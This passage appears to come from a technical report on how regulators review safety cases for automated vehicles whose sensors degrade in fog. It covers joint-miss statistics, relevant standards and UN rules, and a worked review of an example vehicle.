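Consecutive frames of the same pedestrian count as one encounter. At 20 frames a second, a ten-second approach to one pedestrian produces 200 frames, so 3,000 frames may contain only 15 pedestrians. With no joint miss among 15 pedestrians, the upper bound on the joint miss rate is about 18%. Treating all 3,000 frames as separate encounters would wrongly put it at 0.1%.

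Different pedestrians in the same fog bank are not fully independent either. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

*n*_eff = *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of encounters in each fog bank and *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. If 3,000 encounters come from 30 fog banks, with 100 in each and a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about 275 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Running the same dummy through the same chamber 3,000 times has a similar weakness, since it mostly shows that the test is repeatable.

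A fleet can collect road encounters in rare conditions much faster than a single test car. Suppose a vehicle meets ten pedestrians an hour and dense fog fills 1% of its driving time. It would need 30,000 hours of driving to meet 3,000 pedestrians in fog, or about eight years at ten hours a day. A hundred vehicles with human drivers could reach that total in a month, but that month might contain only a few fog banks. The team would do better to collect fewer encounters from each fog bank and cover more places and seasons.

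### What a sound safety argument contains

A sound argument makes a separate independence claim for each condition. A test can refute the claim that "in fog with a visibility of 50 metres, the radar detects a pedestrian 23 metres ahead, whether or not the cameras do", but not the general claim that "the sensors are redundant". In *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems*, Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020) use the term "incomplete redundancy" for sensors that each supply only part of the required information. They propose giving each sensor a defined responsibility, which can change with the environment. The radar might be responsible for finding obstacles in fog, but never for reading lane markings.

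Each claim then needs evidence, preferably counts of joint misses with an upper bound. Adding up separate scores is no substitute. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* rates each sensor's contribution *q* from 0 to 1 and combines the ratings as

1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…

Two cameras rated 0.5 in fog score 0.75 together, and five score 0.97. Ferreira and Fallahi, who developed the framework, state that the combined score is not a probability and that users have to model correlated degradation separately. The score resembles the chance that at least one of several independent cameras detects an object.

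Their framework does have a rule worth copying, which is to reject any design that fails the safety check, however much money it saves. A reviewer can apply the same rule to weather and reject a system that fails in fog, even if its results in sunshine are excellent. The framework also checks each direction around the vehicle separately, which would reveal when a low sun blinds the cameras and lidar only straight ahead.

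The argument must also state the operating limits, how the vehicle detects that it is near one, and how far it travels before it has slowed down. Exposure data show how many pedestrians the vehicle will meet in each condition on the roads where it will run. After release, the operator compares these figures with experience, including the distance at which each channel first detected people in fog. The safety case should state in advance which results would lead the operator to withdraw a claim or suspend service.

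### What standards and regulators require

ISO 21448 requires developers to identify triggering conditions, test how the system responds to them, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. That risk includes hazardous scenarios nobody has thought of yet, so the work continues after release. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case and its independent assessment. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, draws on both ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to give guidance on designing and validating automated driving systems. None of the three sets a maximum joint miss rate for fog, so the developer proposes a target and has to justify it.

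The United Nations has taken a similar approach. Its vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which each signatory, including the United States, is expected to start bringing into its own law.

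According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the draft global text requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, a valid safety case, a suitable test environment and a way to monitor vehicles after release. Japan's representative explained that both texts rely more on these requirements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This leaves room for new sensors and new kinds of evidence, but the treatment of shared weather then depends heavily on who reviews the safety case.

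UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July 2026 gave countries six months to object, so the regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A guidance document on safety cases and test environments (contents listed in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) went to the forum in November 2026, with a vote expected in March. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules the beginning of a framework rather than "the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

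The draft global regulation also requires vehicles to record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. When weather affects several sensor channels at once, the useful data are each channel's detections before fusion, which investigators did not have after the Ford crash in San Antonio.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets EU rules for driverless vehicles. It lists "heavy rain or low sunlight glaring cameras" as examples of critical scenarios, which manufacturers have to cover. It puts component failures in a separate category, so the division between faults and triggering conditions can leave the same gap as in the ISO standards. It also defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable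 situations. A reviewer should insist on that comparison for fog alone as well as for all weather combined.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a March 2026 amendment on automated parking, offers a useful model for a fog rule. Under the amendment, the manufacturer specifies the smallest object that its vehicle can detect and react to, testers put that object in the vehicle's path, and the approval authority sets the pass mark. A fog rule could work the same way. The manufacturer would declare the thickest fog and the highest speed at which its vehicle can still stop for a pedestrian.

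Rules for driver assistance are less strict. A separate United Nations regulation allows for such a system failing to recognise certain environmental conditions, and relies on the driver to stay in control.

### Reviewing the example vehicle

Suppose the maker of the example vehicle wants approval for it to drive at 50 km/h in fog with a visibility of 50 metres. The table lists statements from the maker's imaginary safety case, each a common sign of a weak argument.

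| Statement | Weakness | What the reviewer should request |
|---|---|---|
| "The vehicle has four independent channels." | It names no condition, and fog weakens three of the four | A separate claim for each condition |
| "Each camera misses 0.6% of objects, so both miss 0.0036%." | It multiplies averages over all weather; the worked example gave 0.25% | Joint misses, counted in each kind of weather |
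| "No joint miss occurred in 60,000 foggy frames." | At 200 frames each, that is 300 pedestrians, so the upper bound is 1% | The number of separate pedestrians and fog banks |
| "Detection remained reliable in severe synthetic fog." | "Severe" has no visibility attached | Tests at a measured visibility, with all sensors in the same fog |
| "The fused system outperforms every single sensor." | The network may depend on lidar | Results with each sensor removed or degraded |
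| "The monitor stops the vehicle if fog becomes too thick." | The monitor may share the cameras' weaknesses | Its miss rate, and the distance covered before the vehicle slows |
| "Test cars drove a million kilometres without a weather-related crash." | With fog in 1% of driving, only about 10,000 of those kilometres were foggy | Distance driven and pedestrians met in each condition |

Leaving these statements aside, the sensors have little safety margin in this fog. A clean lidar's range exceeds the 23-metre stopping distance by only about 3 metres, and a dirty window that passes half the light cuts the range to 19 metres, which is too short. At 23 metres, the cameras retain about a quarter of their clear-air contrast. The application therefore depends mainly on the radar. Because the radar networks tested so far have been poor at finding pedestrians, the reviewer should refuse the application.

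Slowing to 30 km/h shortens the vehicle's stopping distance to 10 metres. At that distance the cameras retain 55% of their contrast, and even the dirty lidar has 9 metres to spare. Slowing down therefore restores some of the redundancy that the fog removed. The maker would still have to confirm this by counting joint misses at 10 metres, with both clean and dirty sensors.

The approval also needs a minimum visibility. When fog cuts visibility to 20 metres, the dirty lidar's range falls to about 11 metres, only one metre more than the vehicle needs to stop. The vehicle would have to leave the road before the fog became that thick.
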